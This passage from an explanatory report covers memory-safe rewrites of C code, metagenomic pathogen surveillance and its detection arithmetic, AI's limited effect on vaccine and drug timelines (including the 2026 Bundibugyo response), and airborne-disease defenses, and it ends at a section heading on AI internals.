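A maintainer who has written C for twenty years may not know Rust, and a translation that no one understands will decay. Bradley and Sastry want to involve maintainers early and set aside $10 million to support them. Sumner kept the new code as close as possible to the old so that his team would recognize it, but this carried over some unsafe patterns, which the team plans to remove later. IDEAS instead requires safe code from the start, which moves the program further from what its maintainers know.

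Fil-C, a compiler by Filip Pizlo, avoids the problem by keeping the code in C. It builds existing C and C++ programs, often with few changes, and adds checks that stop a program before it misuses memory. Maintainers keep the code they know, and there is no translation step to introduce new logic errors. However, the programs run more slowly and use more memory. For a mail server with capacity to spare, this may well be better than a rewrite, but the overhead is harder to accept in a browser or an operating system. New hardware can do some of this checking with less overhead. Wallach points to memory checks in Apple's latest phones and computers, but older machines lack them.

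### Old code or new code first

Google's Android operating system is the best evidence for a slower approach. Memory errors fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Wallach describes the method as rewriting sensitive code in Rust bit by bit, but much of the drop came from writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone.

Writing new code in a safer language can work without rewriting the old code, because programmers keep finding and fixing flaws in it. If they remove half of the remaining memory flaws every two years and add no new ones, an eighth are left after six years. A translation replaces code that has had years of correction with new code that hasn't, and Hassnain's results show how easily new logic errors get in. For a project with active developers, writing new code safely is therefore probably the better first step.

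The argument is weaker for software that hardly anyone works on. Dnsmasq, a small network program in many home routers, had one main maintainer when researchers disclosed several memory flaws in it in 2017. Such a project adds little new code, so a rule about new code barely affects it. Its flaws can survive for years because few people look for them. AI tools now make these flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find.

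Rewriting makes most sense for small, widely used programs of this kind, especially parsers, the code that reads files and messages from outside. Wallach suggests that hand-written parsers may account for 80% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. A rewritten parser is also relatively easy to check, because a computer can feed millions of files to the old and new versions and compare their output. Code for old industrial controllers is harder to rewrite, since some may have no Rust compiler.

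## Detecting outbreaks early

Computers can't detect outbreaks alone, because people have to collect sewage, nasal swabs or patients' specimens week after week. Most biosurveillance programs test these samples for particular germs with PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but each test finds only the germs it was designed to find.

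Metagenomic sequencing reads short fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a virus that nobody has seen before. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed sequencing rivers and wastewater around the world and looking for anything growing exponentially. Today's Nucleic Acid Observatory is far smaller than that proposal. It began at MIT, now belongs to the nonprofit SecureBio, and changed its name to SecureBio Detection in March 2026.

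### From a sample to an alarm

| Step | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Utilities draw sewage, field staff collect swabs, clinics and airports hand over specimens | Permission and fieldwork |
| Extract | Laboratory staff separate genetic material from everything else | Bench labor and chemicals |
| Sequence | A machine reads millions or billions of short fragments, called reads | Materials |
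| Match | Software compares the reads with known genomes | Computing |
| Flag | Software and experts pick out reads that look engineered, unfamiliar or fast-growing | Research labor |
| Confirm | Staff rule out contamination and test again | Labor and materials |
| Alert | Health officials decide whether to act | Permission |

Swabs take the most work to collect. In Boston, four field samplers working most weekdays collect 300 to 800 a week, according to posts by SecureBio (2025). Sequencing costs about $3 per billion bases on Illumina machines and about $300 on Oxford Nanopore's, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025). Wastewater needs the cheaper Illumina sequencing because a pathogen makes up so little of it. Swabs contain far more of the pathogen, so laboratories can use Nanopore machines, which deliver data within a day.

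Software automatically sends an alert when a read matches a dangerous virus. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* also describes a search for chimeras, reads that join part of a known virus to material that doesn't belong there, which can be a sign of genetic engineering. Another program then pieces together the surrounding genome from overlapping reads. One flagged chimera joined cytomegalovirus to synthetic material. It turned out to be harmless and most likely came from vaccine research laboratory waste.

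Software can also look for sequences whose share keeps growing. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) had hoped to be using such a system by the end of March 2025, but found that its software first had to handle rare and ambiguous sequences better.

### The detection arithmetic

How early an alarm can come depends on how many reads the pathogen contributes. Suppose a laboratory sequences n reads a week, the pathogen makes up a fraction r of the reads for each 1% of people newly infected that week, and the alarm needs k of the pathogen's reads. The reads add up from week to week, so the alarm comes when the share of people infected since the outbreak began reaches

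k / (n × r) percent

The fraction r is tiny and hard to measure. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for virus detection and monitoring* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) estimates it by comparing sequencing data from earlier wastewater studies with infection rates in the same places. For SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, r ranged from 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ across studies, a 630-fold difference. An earlier version, *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for pathogen early detection*, gives average sequencing needs that imply r is about 10⁻⁸ for SARS-CoV-2 and 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ for norovirus, a stomach virus that spreads through feces.

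With a billion reads a week, about what SecureBio's partners get from one wastewater sample, the formula gives these results:

| Virus | r | Reads per 1% infected | Alarm at k = 100 | Alarm at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, average | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,400 | 0.07% infected | 0.007% infected |
| SARS-CoV-2, highest r | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 240 | 0.4% infected | 0.04% infected |
| SARS-CoV-2, average | 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 10% infected | 1% infected |
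| SARS-CoV-2, lowest r | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.4 | never | 26% infected |

In a city of a million people, an alarm that goes off when 0.4% of people have been infected comes after about 4,000 infections. Hospitals would notice a virus like SARS-CoV-2 long before 10% of the city had caught it.

Early in an outbreak, infections double at a steady rate, so cutting the alarm threshold F-fold brings the alarm forward by log₂(F) doubling times. A tenfold cut brings it forward by 3.3 doubling times. That is about ten days if infections double every three days, as they did early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and more than three months if they double once a month.

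Sequencing ten times as much or raising r tenfold gains the same ten days. But each further doubling of sequencing gains only three more days and costs twice as much as the one before. Each day saved in handling samples makes detection a day earlier. SecureBio (2026) reports that its network's fastest detection so far, of measles, took seven days from collecting the sample to notifying a local health partner, and that aggressive investment could eventually cut this to three. Saving those four days would speed up detection as much as sequencing 2.5 times as many reads.

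Choosing a better sample raises r more than most changes in the laboratory do. *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* (Grimm and Bradshaw, 2024) simulates pooling and sequencing nasal swabs from the public. The median r for a SARS-CoV-2-like virus was 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ with 100 swabs and 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ with 400, or 20 and 485 times the paper's wastewater figure. The estimates use data from COVID-19 patients, most of them in hospital, with rough adjustments for milder cases.

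The formula stops working for swabs when infections are rare, because the pool has to include an infected person. At 1% weekly incidence, a pool of 400 almost always does. At 0.1%, by the same calculation, about six pools in ten would include nobody infected, and the only remedy would be to swab more people, since more sequencing would not help.

### What programs run today

The largest program in the United States is the National Wastewater Surveillance System, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched in 2020. According to *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025), the federal government put more than $500 million into it between 2021 and 2024. The paper estimates that such a system could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic like COVID-19.

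In January 2026 the CDC's wastewater surveillance system covered more than 1,300 treatment sites serving 147 million people. It ran on about $125 million a year, or 85 cents per person. The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance* reported that the Trump administration had proposed cutting this budget to about $25 million. Most state programs depend entirely on federal money.

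The same article describes two tests of the system on measles. In Colorado, wastewater tested positive about a week before doctors confirmed two cases, and health officials traced 225 contacts and found five more. In Oregon, researchers tested stored sewage and found the virus in samples from about ten weeks before the first reported cases of an outbreak that took 15 weeks to stop. The Oregon test was retrospective, so it shows only what a working system could have caught.

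The CDC also collects nasal swabs and aircraft wastewater from thousands of international travelers. But its funding covers only tests for particular germs, which leaves metagenomic sequencing largely unfunded, according to Grimm, in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*. He proposes spending up to $100 million a year, the same sum that the administration wanted to take from wastewater monitoring. About $80 million would go to the CDC for sequencing:

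- $44 million for swabs at 20 airports, which should reveal a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travelers have caught it.
- $10 million for aircraft wastewater at six airports, with detection before 0.04% of travelers are infected.
- $26 million for patients' samples that have tested negative for known germs.

The detection figures come from simulations. Grimm worked at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would be an obvious candidate to do some of the work. The administration has asked Congress to fund a similar system, Biothreat Radar, which is supposed to identify new pathogens within 24 hours.

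For now, philanthropy pays for much of the metagenomic sequencing of American wastewater. SecureBio and its partners, mostly university laboratories, run a network called CASPER, which was processing samples from twenty cities in October 2025. By March 2026 the network had produced 1.3 trillion reads, more than half of all the metagenomic wastewater data in the main public archive. One grant to the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) included $3.03 million to scale up to three large sequencing runs a week and $350,000 to improve laboratory methods and explore other ways of detecting pathogens.

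CASPER has detected measles 21 times. One detection came from a single case in an area of more than a million people, far earlier than expected from the table. A few reads may be enough to detect a known virus that is normally absent. SecureBio notes that it can't judge CASPER's sensitivity to measles without knowing how many cases CASPER missed.

The British program mSCAPE is developing metagenomic surveillance. A 2023 UK study, *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses*, found that untargeted sequencing of wastewater was not sensitive enough to track viral variants. In 2023, the EU's disease agency published a framework for turning genomic surveillance into public health action.

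### Where cheap research helps

Sorting flagged reads is the clearest use of automated research here. If software wrongly flags one read in ten million, a sample of a billion reads produces a hundred false flags. SecureBio's reviewers risked falling behind as the data grew, so the group had frontier AI models do the first stage of review. The models receive the flagged reads, the software's notes, written criteria and a tool for searching genome databases, and they settle the clear-cut cases. This cut the human review load by about 80%. SecureBio gives no figure for how often the models dismiss a read that an expert would have kept, the error that matters most in a system built to catch rare events.

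Fewer false alarms also allow a lower threshold k, which has to be high enough to keep noise from setting off the alarm. Much of the work is investigation that an agent could plausibly do. For instance, when mumps turned up downstream from an international airport, its sequence differed from the circulating strains and the American vaccine but exactly matched a vaccine used abroad, so the likely source was a recently vaccinated traveler.

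Recognizing a truly new pathogen is harder because there is no known sequence to match. Grimm expects models that predict protein shapes to help, since an unfamiliar sequence may still encode a protein that resembles one influenza uses to enter cells. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes another approach, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more than 1.5 trillion bases of genetic material from wastewater. The model did well on benchmarks, including tests of recognizing human pathogens, but that is still some way from picking out one new virus in a live sample.

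AI could also speed up the design of PCR tests, which fail when a virus mutates at the spot where the test binds. EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses* (2026) describes two unrelated measles cases in Wisconsin, one of which wastewater testing missed. The missed virus was of a type that caused 5% to 10% of US measles cases in 2025. Officials later released a modified procedure that detects this type better. An agent could compare every test in use with newly published genomes each day and propose replacements, though a laboratory would still have to validate them. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* recommends sequencing as a backup when PCR tests fail in this way.

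Combining data sources is tedious work that also suits agents. An odd genetic sequence in local sewage might matter much more if a nearby hospital also has unexplained pneumonia cases. But the records are in incompatible systems. CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found no standardized data systems and no central authority to direct surveillance across agencies. Agents can convert file formats, but they can't decide who may see the data. In *Data*, SecureBio promises to share as much as possible within the access restrictions its partners request.

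Detection is also a relatively safe field to speed up. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange argues that protein design tools help attackers as much as defenders, while tools for detecting engineered organisms and tracing their origin give attackers no advantage. He adds that releasing a tool protects nobody unless defenders want it and can fit it into their work.

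### Is analysis the bottleneck?

SecureBio's experience partly supports the claim. The growing number of flags threatened to overwhelm its expert reviewers, and weak software delayed the search for sequences that were becoming more common. But the network already had samples and money for sequencing, which most programs lack.

Better software can lower k, but it can't recognize a virus that left no reads. At a three-day doubling time, lowering k from 100 reads to 10 would gain about ten days, and lowering it to 1, the minimum, would gain about twenty in total. Raising r from the lowest value that Grimm and colleagues found for SARS-CoV-2 to the highest would gain 28 days. Some of that difference in r comes from the sewers, which are hard to change, and some from laboratory methods. Improving those methods also takes research labor, but each idea has to be tested in a physical experiment.

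*Early-Season Detection of Influenza A(H3N2) Subclade K in Wastewater, Colorado, USA, 2025–2026* reports that the state laboratory sequenced one influenza gene from 649 wastewater samples, and only 112 of them (17%) yielded enough of it to identify the variants present. Samples with more virus generally had better coverage of the gene. Further analysis by an agent could not have recovered the sequence missing from the other 537 samples.

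Laboratories can capture known viruses with chemical probes before sequencing, which raises the share of sequencing reads that come from those viruses. Grimm and colleagues estimate that a panel of probes for about 40 respiratory viruses would make detecting a SARS-CoV-2-like virus 24 to 29 times cheaper. But probes may miss an unexpected virus, and finding such viruses is the main reason to sequence everything.

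Analysis becomes the bottleneck only once a program has plenty of data, and removing that bottleneck creates a need for more data. If reviewers can handle five times as many reads, a program could sequence five times as much with the same staff and detect an outbreak about a week earlier, but someone has to pay for the extra sequencing. The CDC's wastewater sites test for particular germs, so they have little metagenomic data to analyze.

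More sampling isn't always worth buying. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, a modeling study, found that environmental sampling detected outbreaks faster than wearable sensors or symptom monitoring, but that its advantage shrank for diseases that spread very easily or cause obvious symptoms. Sequencing is therefore most worthwhile for a virus that spreads unnoticed for weeks.

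### Acting on an alarm

Someone still has to decide what an alarm means. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes a false alarm from 2025. A contractor sequencing city wastewater found pieces of SARS-CoV-2 next to apparently synthetic material and couldn't rule out something malicious. A report of the finding reached public health leaders just before a holiday weekend. It was full of jargon and unlabeled diagrams and didn't explain how or why the samples were taken. Experts needed several days to establish that the sequence was a laboratory contaminant.

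Better analysis might have caught the contaminant before the report went out. But the center, which is part of Johns Hopkins University, attributes the lost time to officials having no standard procedure for judging such a signal and deciding whom to tell and what to do. The right response depends on the place as well as the germ. Anthrax in the wastewater of Uvalde, Texas, is no surprise because it occurs naturally there, while a detection of Nipah virus in Nashville is probably a laboratory error and calls for a second test.

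False alarms also make officials less willing to act on the next alarm. BioWatch, a federal program that monitors the air in US cities for biological weapons, lost the trust of state and local partners because of false alarms. In 2024, several wastewater sites suddenly detected H5 bird flu. The tests can't distinguish human from animal sources, so health departments needed costly investigations to trace the virus to milk processing plants and water used to wash farm vehicles.

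Automated research can do some of the groundwork, such as identifying which genetic sequences are normal in each city's sewage and drafting plain-language reports. It can't give a health officer the authority to close a school, or the confidence to do so based on ten sequencing reads. The center's main example of success is PulseNet, a US network that sequences the bacteria behind food poisoning. PulseNet introduced sequencing in phases, along with standard methods, shared data systems and trained staff in the states. It prevents an estimated 270,000 illnesses a year.

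## Developing vaccines, drugs and other protection against disease

An early warning of an outbreak is most useful if health services soon have a vaccine or drug to give people. Getting from a new pathogen's genetic sequence to protected people takes seven steps. Researchers choose a target, usually a protein on the pathogen's surface or one that it needs to multiply. They design a candidate, which may be a vaccine that trains the immune system to recognize the target, or an antibody or drug that blocks it. They test the candidate in cells and animals, and then in people. A regulator reviews the results, factories make doses, and health services distribute them.

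Trials in people usually have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a small group. Phase 2 tests for signs that the candidate works, typically in a few hundred people. In Phase 3, thousands of people receive either the candidate or a comparison, and researchers count how many in each group fall ill.

### How long the steps take

Work before human trials takes 4 to 7 years, and the trials take another 10.5 years on average, according to Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took less than a year in all. Its design took 36 hours, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases.

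| Step | Ordinary development (rough averages) | Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and design a candidate | 4 to 7 years, together with the next step | 36 hours |
| Test in cells and animals | see above | 9 weeks until the first human dose |
| Phase 1 and 2 trials | 5 to 6 years | 19 weeks until Phase 3 began |
| Phase 3 trial | about 3 years | 18 weeks until the company applied for authorization |
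| Regulator's review | about 1 year | 18 days |
| Manufacture | often a year or more, partly during Phase 3 | began during the trials |
| Distribution | months to years | began within days of authorization |

Developers saved most of this time by overlapping the steps. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people in its Phase 3 trial within three months. Infections were common enough that the trial soon produced a result. The 36 hours also don't include years of earlier research on related coronaviruses, which had shown which protein to use and how to keep it in the right shape.

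### What faster design would buy

The speed-up formula gives very different results for ordinary development and for an emergency. Suppose an ordinary project takes 5.5 years to reach trials and another 10.5 years after that. If AI made the pre-trial work ten times as fast, the total would fall from 16 years to about 11, a speed-up of 1.45 times. The real speed-up would be smaller, because the pre-trial work includes animal tests that AI can't hurry much.

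Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine received US authorization 342 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Designing the vaccine instantly would have brought authorization forward by a day and a half. Halving the 277 days between the first human dose and authorization would have saved more than four months.

Drug development has more room for improvement than vaccine development. A vaccine developer can often take a surface protein from a new virus and put it into a delivery system that already works, but a new antiviral drug has no equivalent starting point, and finding a molecule can take years. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites a company that reported reaching a drug candidate for a lung disease in 18 months instead of the usual five or six years. A similar saving for antivirals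 would help even in an emergency, although 18 months is still far too long for the first wave.

The laboratory work around drug design can also go faster, but this costs money. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that says it can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. To speed up the rest, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

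### What AI can now design

Researchers measure progress in design mostly by the hit rate, the share of tested designs that bind to their target in the laboratory. Older computational methods generally had hit rates below 1%, and below 0.01% for some targets, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. Researchers had to make and screen large numbers of designs to find a good one.

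Recent rates are far higher. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports that 29 of 35 small proteins (83%) bound a target used in cancer therapy. Of the nine nanobodies (small antibody fragments) designed for a second target that cells could produce, four bound it. *BoltzGen* tested at most 15 nanobodies against each of nine harder targets, which were unlike any protein with a known bound structure. For six of the nine, it found binders of nanomolar strength, which is roughly what a drug needs.

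Success rates depend heavily on the target. *Unified all-atom molecule generation with neural fields* (2025) describes a method for redesigning one loop of a known antibody. The redesigned antibodies bound 45% of the time when their binding site on the target was rigid and 2% of the time when it was flexible. Success rates also depend on who uses the tools. In a competition to design proteins for a cancer treatment, 707 of 12,000 designs (about 6%) worked, but teams' rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%, according to *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*.

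Laboratory results from one round of design can help AI agents design better molecules in the next. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents designed about 1,000 short strands of genetic material per round, and a laboratory tested which ones bound a protein. The hit rate for one protein was 10.2% in the first round. It fell to 3.7% in the second, when the team began to exclude strands that stuck to the test material, and rose to 33.5% in the third. Agents can shorten the design stage of each round, but the laboratory still has to make and test the strands.

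The best test on a pathogen is AIntibody, a blinded competition on the COVID-19 virus in which the organizers tested 511 antibodies from 29 organizations under identical conditions. Aureka (2026), a company reporting its own win, says that its best antibody bound about 2,000 times as tightly as the one it started from, and that teams had 14 days for each task. The target is one of the most studied proteins in the world, and the organizers supplied screening data that nobody would have for a new virus.

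Besides binding to its target, an antibody has to stop the virus, leave healthy tissue alone, and survive manufacture and storage. The hit rates give little information about these other properties, and *ProteoCraft* calls for further tests of specificity and biological activity.

Few AI-designed medicines have gone far in human trials. GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines (2026) engineered with AI to need only two doses a year, is among the most advanced. The company reports that a single dose kept signs of inflammation down for at least six months in early trials. A long-lasting antibody would also be useful for protecting people during an outbreak. The company is now running two Phase 3 trials to find out whether GB-0895 prevents asthma attacks. These trials count each patient's attacks over 52 weeks, and better drug design doesn't shorten that period.

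### Whether better candidates make trials faster

Dario Amodei suggested in an interview that as AI designs better drugs, clinical trials could take about a year. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 90% of the drugs that enter trials fail, and AI may well lower that share. But researchers would still have to recruit patients, ship doses to clinics and wait for the disease to take its course.

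Her main example is osteoporosis, in which bones become brittle. A rat model predicts so well which drugs will work that 83.7% of Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage trials. Proving that a drug prevents fractures requires following 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. Even with good candidates, these trials remained long and expensive, and investment dried up.

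Better vaccine and drug candidates make a successful response more likely because they fail less often, even though they don't shorten any single trial. This matters a great deal when only a few candidates are available. If two candidates each have an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%, compared with 75% if each has a 50% chance.

A more effective product can also need a smaller trial. A standard formula gives the number of people required in each group:

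n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who fall ill without the vaccine, p₂ is the share who fall ill with it, and 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual threshold. If 1% of unvaccinated people fall ill during the trial, testing a vaccine that prevents half of the cases takes about 4,700 people per group, and testing one that prevents 90% takes about 1,050.

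But regulators also want to know about side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in a thousand, researchers must vaccinate about 3,000 people, however well the vaccine works. The saving is therefore smaller for the trial as a whole than for testing whether the vaccine works.

A larger saving comes from measuring a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner than the illness itself. In November 2026, Invivyd (2026) announced positive Phase 3 results for a COVID-19 antibody by measuring how strongly participants' blood blocked the virus, without counting infections. It predicted 70–90% protection over 90 days. The company plans to seek accelerated approval on this basis while it continues to collect infection data. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *Invivyd plans FDA run for COVID-19 preventative* point out that the result is still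 a projection.

This shortcut works only because researchers already know from earlier antibodies how blocking strength relates to protection. Nobody knows that for a new virus at the start of an outbreak, and establishing such a link can take years. Teslo found that regulators took 12 years to accept bone density as a substitute for fractures, mostly because the data were scattered among companies and nobody had much reason to pay for combining them. An agent could do the analysis quickly, but the companies would still have to share their data.

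Teslo also doubts that AI can make nearly certain predictions about a drug without many more early trials in people, because today's models are trained mostly on data from cells and animals. She recommends Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator only receives a notice. Industry leaders told her that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States.

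Most of what AI can do to make a drug succeed has to happen before the first human dose, because the molecule is fixed once trials begin. After that, even excluding one group of patients means amending the protocol, which costs $150,000 to $300,000 and takes three to six months, according to Owl Posting.

### What biomedical researchers expect

Hebenstreit and colleagues applied a version of the speed-up formula to a hypothetical three-year biomedical project, with 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of laboratory work. The laboratory work includes 3 months of biological waiting that nothing can shorten. They assume current AI doubles the speed of everything except the waiting, which would cut the project to 19.5 months. A far more advanced AI that did the thinking and writing 100 times as fast and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times as fast would cut it to 3.6 months, 3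 of them biological waiting.

They then asked eight senior researchers whether such speeds were plausible for projects they had led. Seven of the eight thought a 25-fold speed-up in running experiments was an overestimate, and all seven who answered the question thought the same of a 100-fold speed-up in designing experiments. The researchers found large gains more believable for ethics paperwork and writing up results. One noted that taking blood samples from 200 people takes a definite amount of time.

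Only eight people gave their views, and they did so in 2025, before most of the progress in AI agents. People may also underrate changes to their own work. But the group's doubts about experiments are based on waiting times, which better models don't remove. If laboratory work didn't speed up at all, even thinking 100 times as fast would shorten the project, which includes no clinical trial, only to 12.2 months, about a third of its original length.

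### The 100 Days Mission and its first real test

CEPI and its partners want the world to have safe and effective vaccines, drugs and tests within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat, a goal they call the 100 Days Mission. In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which monitors progress, concluded that the target was not yet achievable in many areas (Pasteur Network, *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*, 2026). Most candidates had stalled at Phase 1, and drugs were the most serious gap, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026). Funding had fallen for most diseases and depended heavily on the United States, which had cancelled several vaccine contracts.

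On May 17, 2026, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. No approved vaccine for the virus existed. Researchers had known of it since 2007, but it had caused only two earlier outbreaks, so they had concentrated on its more common relative, according to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?*

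The early steps went quickly. The University of Oxford took its vaccine from concept to clinic in eight weeks, one of the developers said in Premium Times' *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*. By mid-July, the Serum Institute of India had made about 620,000 doses in only two weeks, according to Reuters' *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* (2026). Vaccines of this type reached their first human trial in half the time they took in the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic.

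On day 100, August 25, two vaccines were in Phase 1 trials, but the organizers of Tumaini, the trial that would show whether they prevent disease, were still writing its protocol. In mid-October, the organizers were still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). The first participants received a vaccine on October 23, but it was Ervebo, an existing vaccine against the more common virus, according to UA.News' *DR Congo begins Bundibugyo virus vaccine trials*.

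WHO's advisers recommended the two new vaccines for Tumaini in early November, after reviewing Phase 1 data. The first participant received Oxford's vaccine on November 30, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). By that date, day 197, confirmed cases in the country had grown from about 2,500 at the first Phase 1 injection to more than 12,100, and nearly 6,000 people had died. Nobody could say how long the testing would take, according to WFTV's *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026), an Associated Press story.

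Faster design would have gained almost nothing here, because the doses were ready at least 20 weeks before the efficacy trial used them. In the meantime, the developers needed safety data, the trial's organizers needed approvals, and staff had to prepare for work in a region where armed groups attack health workers.

Tumaini's design shows how a good protocol saves time. It offers vaccines to contacts of confirmed patients, a strategy called ring vaccination. Contacts face a much higher risk than the general public, so differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people appear sooner. By the formula above, if 5% of unvaccinated participants fall ill instead of 1%, a trial of a vaccine that prevents 90% of cases needs about 200 people per group instead of 1,050. Real ring trials need more, because contacts of the same patient tend to share the same risk. Tumaini can also add new vaccines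 under the same protocol, so the next candidate won't need a new trial.

### Preparing before an outbreak

Research labor matters more between outbreaks, when a step that takes six months doesn't delay anyone's treatment. Moulange notes that defenders also have to prepare for all of the more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect people, since an attacker could choose any of them. But the viruses that infect people belong to only about two dozen families, and work on one virus often helps with others in its family, so CEPI wants to prepare for whole families instead of single viruses.

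Bundibugyo belongs to one of the virus families for which preparation is most advanced, and the gaps CEPI found are a useful list of work to do. Developers had antigen designs and some early vaccine constructs from work on related viruses. But they had hardly any data on how well vaccines made with the fastest methods would work against Bundibugyo, and in August they still had no rapid way to measure an immune response to it. Laboratories had useful samples from survivors, but arranging to move them across borders delayed their use.

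Automated research could help fill the first two gaps for many viruses at once. Agents could design vaccine candidates for every known member of a family, predict which existing antibodies also work against its neglected members, plan the animal studies and analyze the results. They could draft trial protocols, consent forms and regulatory filings for each family, so that staff would only have to fill in local details once an outbreak begins. They could also draft agreements for sharing samples, although governments would still have to sign them.

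The Uganda Virus Research Institute began work on Bundibugyo quickly because it already had tests, chemicals and survivor samples. One of its researchers told CEPI that without them, its scientists could only have watched. Most of that preparation took place in laboratories and clinics, so AI agents could have planned it but not carried it out.

Preparing manufacturing methods in advance also helps. When a company changes only the target of an approved vaccine, regulators can rely on what they already know about the rest. Moderna's change to a vaccine for the omicron variant of COVID-19, for example, took nine weeks to get approval. CEPI calls two of the methods used for Bundibugyo "warm-ready" and wants more like them, so that the next response doesn't depend on only two.

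More designs alone would mostly add to the candidates that have stopped at Phase 1. If Oxford's vaccine had completed Phase 1 before the outbreak and regulators had already approved a trial protocol, the efficacy trial could have started soon after the doses were ready, perhaps four months earlier than it did. Early human trials for rare viruses are therefore worth funding before an outbreak, since nobody can run them quickly once people start to die. Modest sums can be enough to begin, as CEPI first committed up to $8.6 million to Oxford's vaccine.

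The scientists who would do this work also need good tools. Moulange argues that biodefense researchers often get the newest AI models later than companies do, and he wants governments and AI companies to give them priority access. He recommends replacing current guesses about a tool's value with controlled trials that measure how much it speeds up experts.

### Defenses that work against any airborne disease

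Masks, clean indoor air and germ-killing light reduce the spread of anything that travels through the air, including a virus that nobody has sequenced yet, so they can slow an outbreak while developers make a vaccine. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, 60% of those infections would happen in places with good air cleaning, and the cleaning prevents 80% of the infections there. Each person then infects 1.3 others, and the tenth round of transmission from one case produces about 14 new cases instead of about 9,500. Few places could meet these assumptions today, and people would still infect each other at home.

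An N95 respirator, a tight-fitting mask, filters out at least 95% of the smallest particles it is tested against if no air leaks around the edges. Hospitals in many countries ran short of them in early 2020. Reusable rubber respirators last much longer and are easy to store, but they muffle speech and many people dislike wearing them. Engineers can measure leaks in minutes, so AI agents can check new designs fairly quickly, though they need volunteers with many kinds of faces. The main limits on masks are how many a country has bought and whether people wear them.

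Ventilation and filters remove infectious particles from a room. In a well-mixed room, the amount left in the air is inversely proportional to how fast the air is replaced or cleaned. If a classroom's air is replaced twice an hour and the school adds filters that provide the equivalent of four more air changes an hour, the concentration falls to a third of its previous level. Ventilation and filters do little to protect two people talking face to face. The principle has been understood for decades, so the obstacles are the cost of equipment and electricity and the number of buildings that need work.

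Far-ultraviolet light has more to gain from research. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet light damages skin and eyes, so people can't stand in its beam. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometers, and the outermost layers of the skin and eyes absorb most of it before it reaches living cells. In a 2022 experiment, researchers kept releasing bacteria into a room-sized chamber, and far-ultraviolet lamps reduced the number in the air by about 98%.

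The lamps are still expensive, and their light turns some of the oxygen in the air into ozone, which irritates the lungs. Researchers also have limited evidence on how years of exposure to the light affect people. Agents could help by simulating airflow and ozone in thousands of room layouts, or by searching for cheaper light sources. But to learn whether the lamps prevent infections in schools or nursing homes, researchers have to install them in many buildings, leave similar buildings without them and count who falls ill over at least one winter.

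## Understanding what AI models do internally

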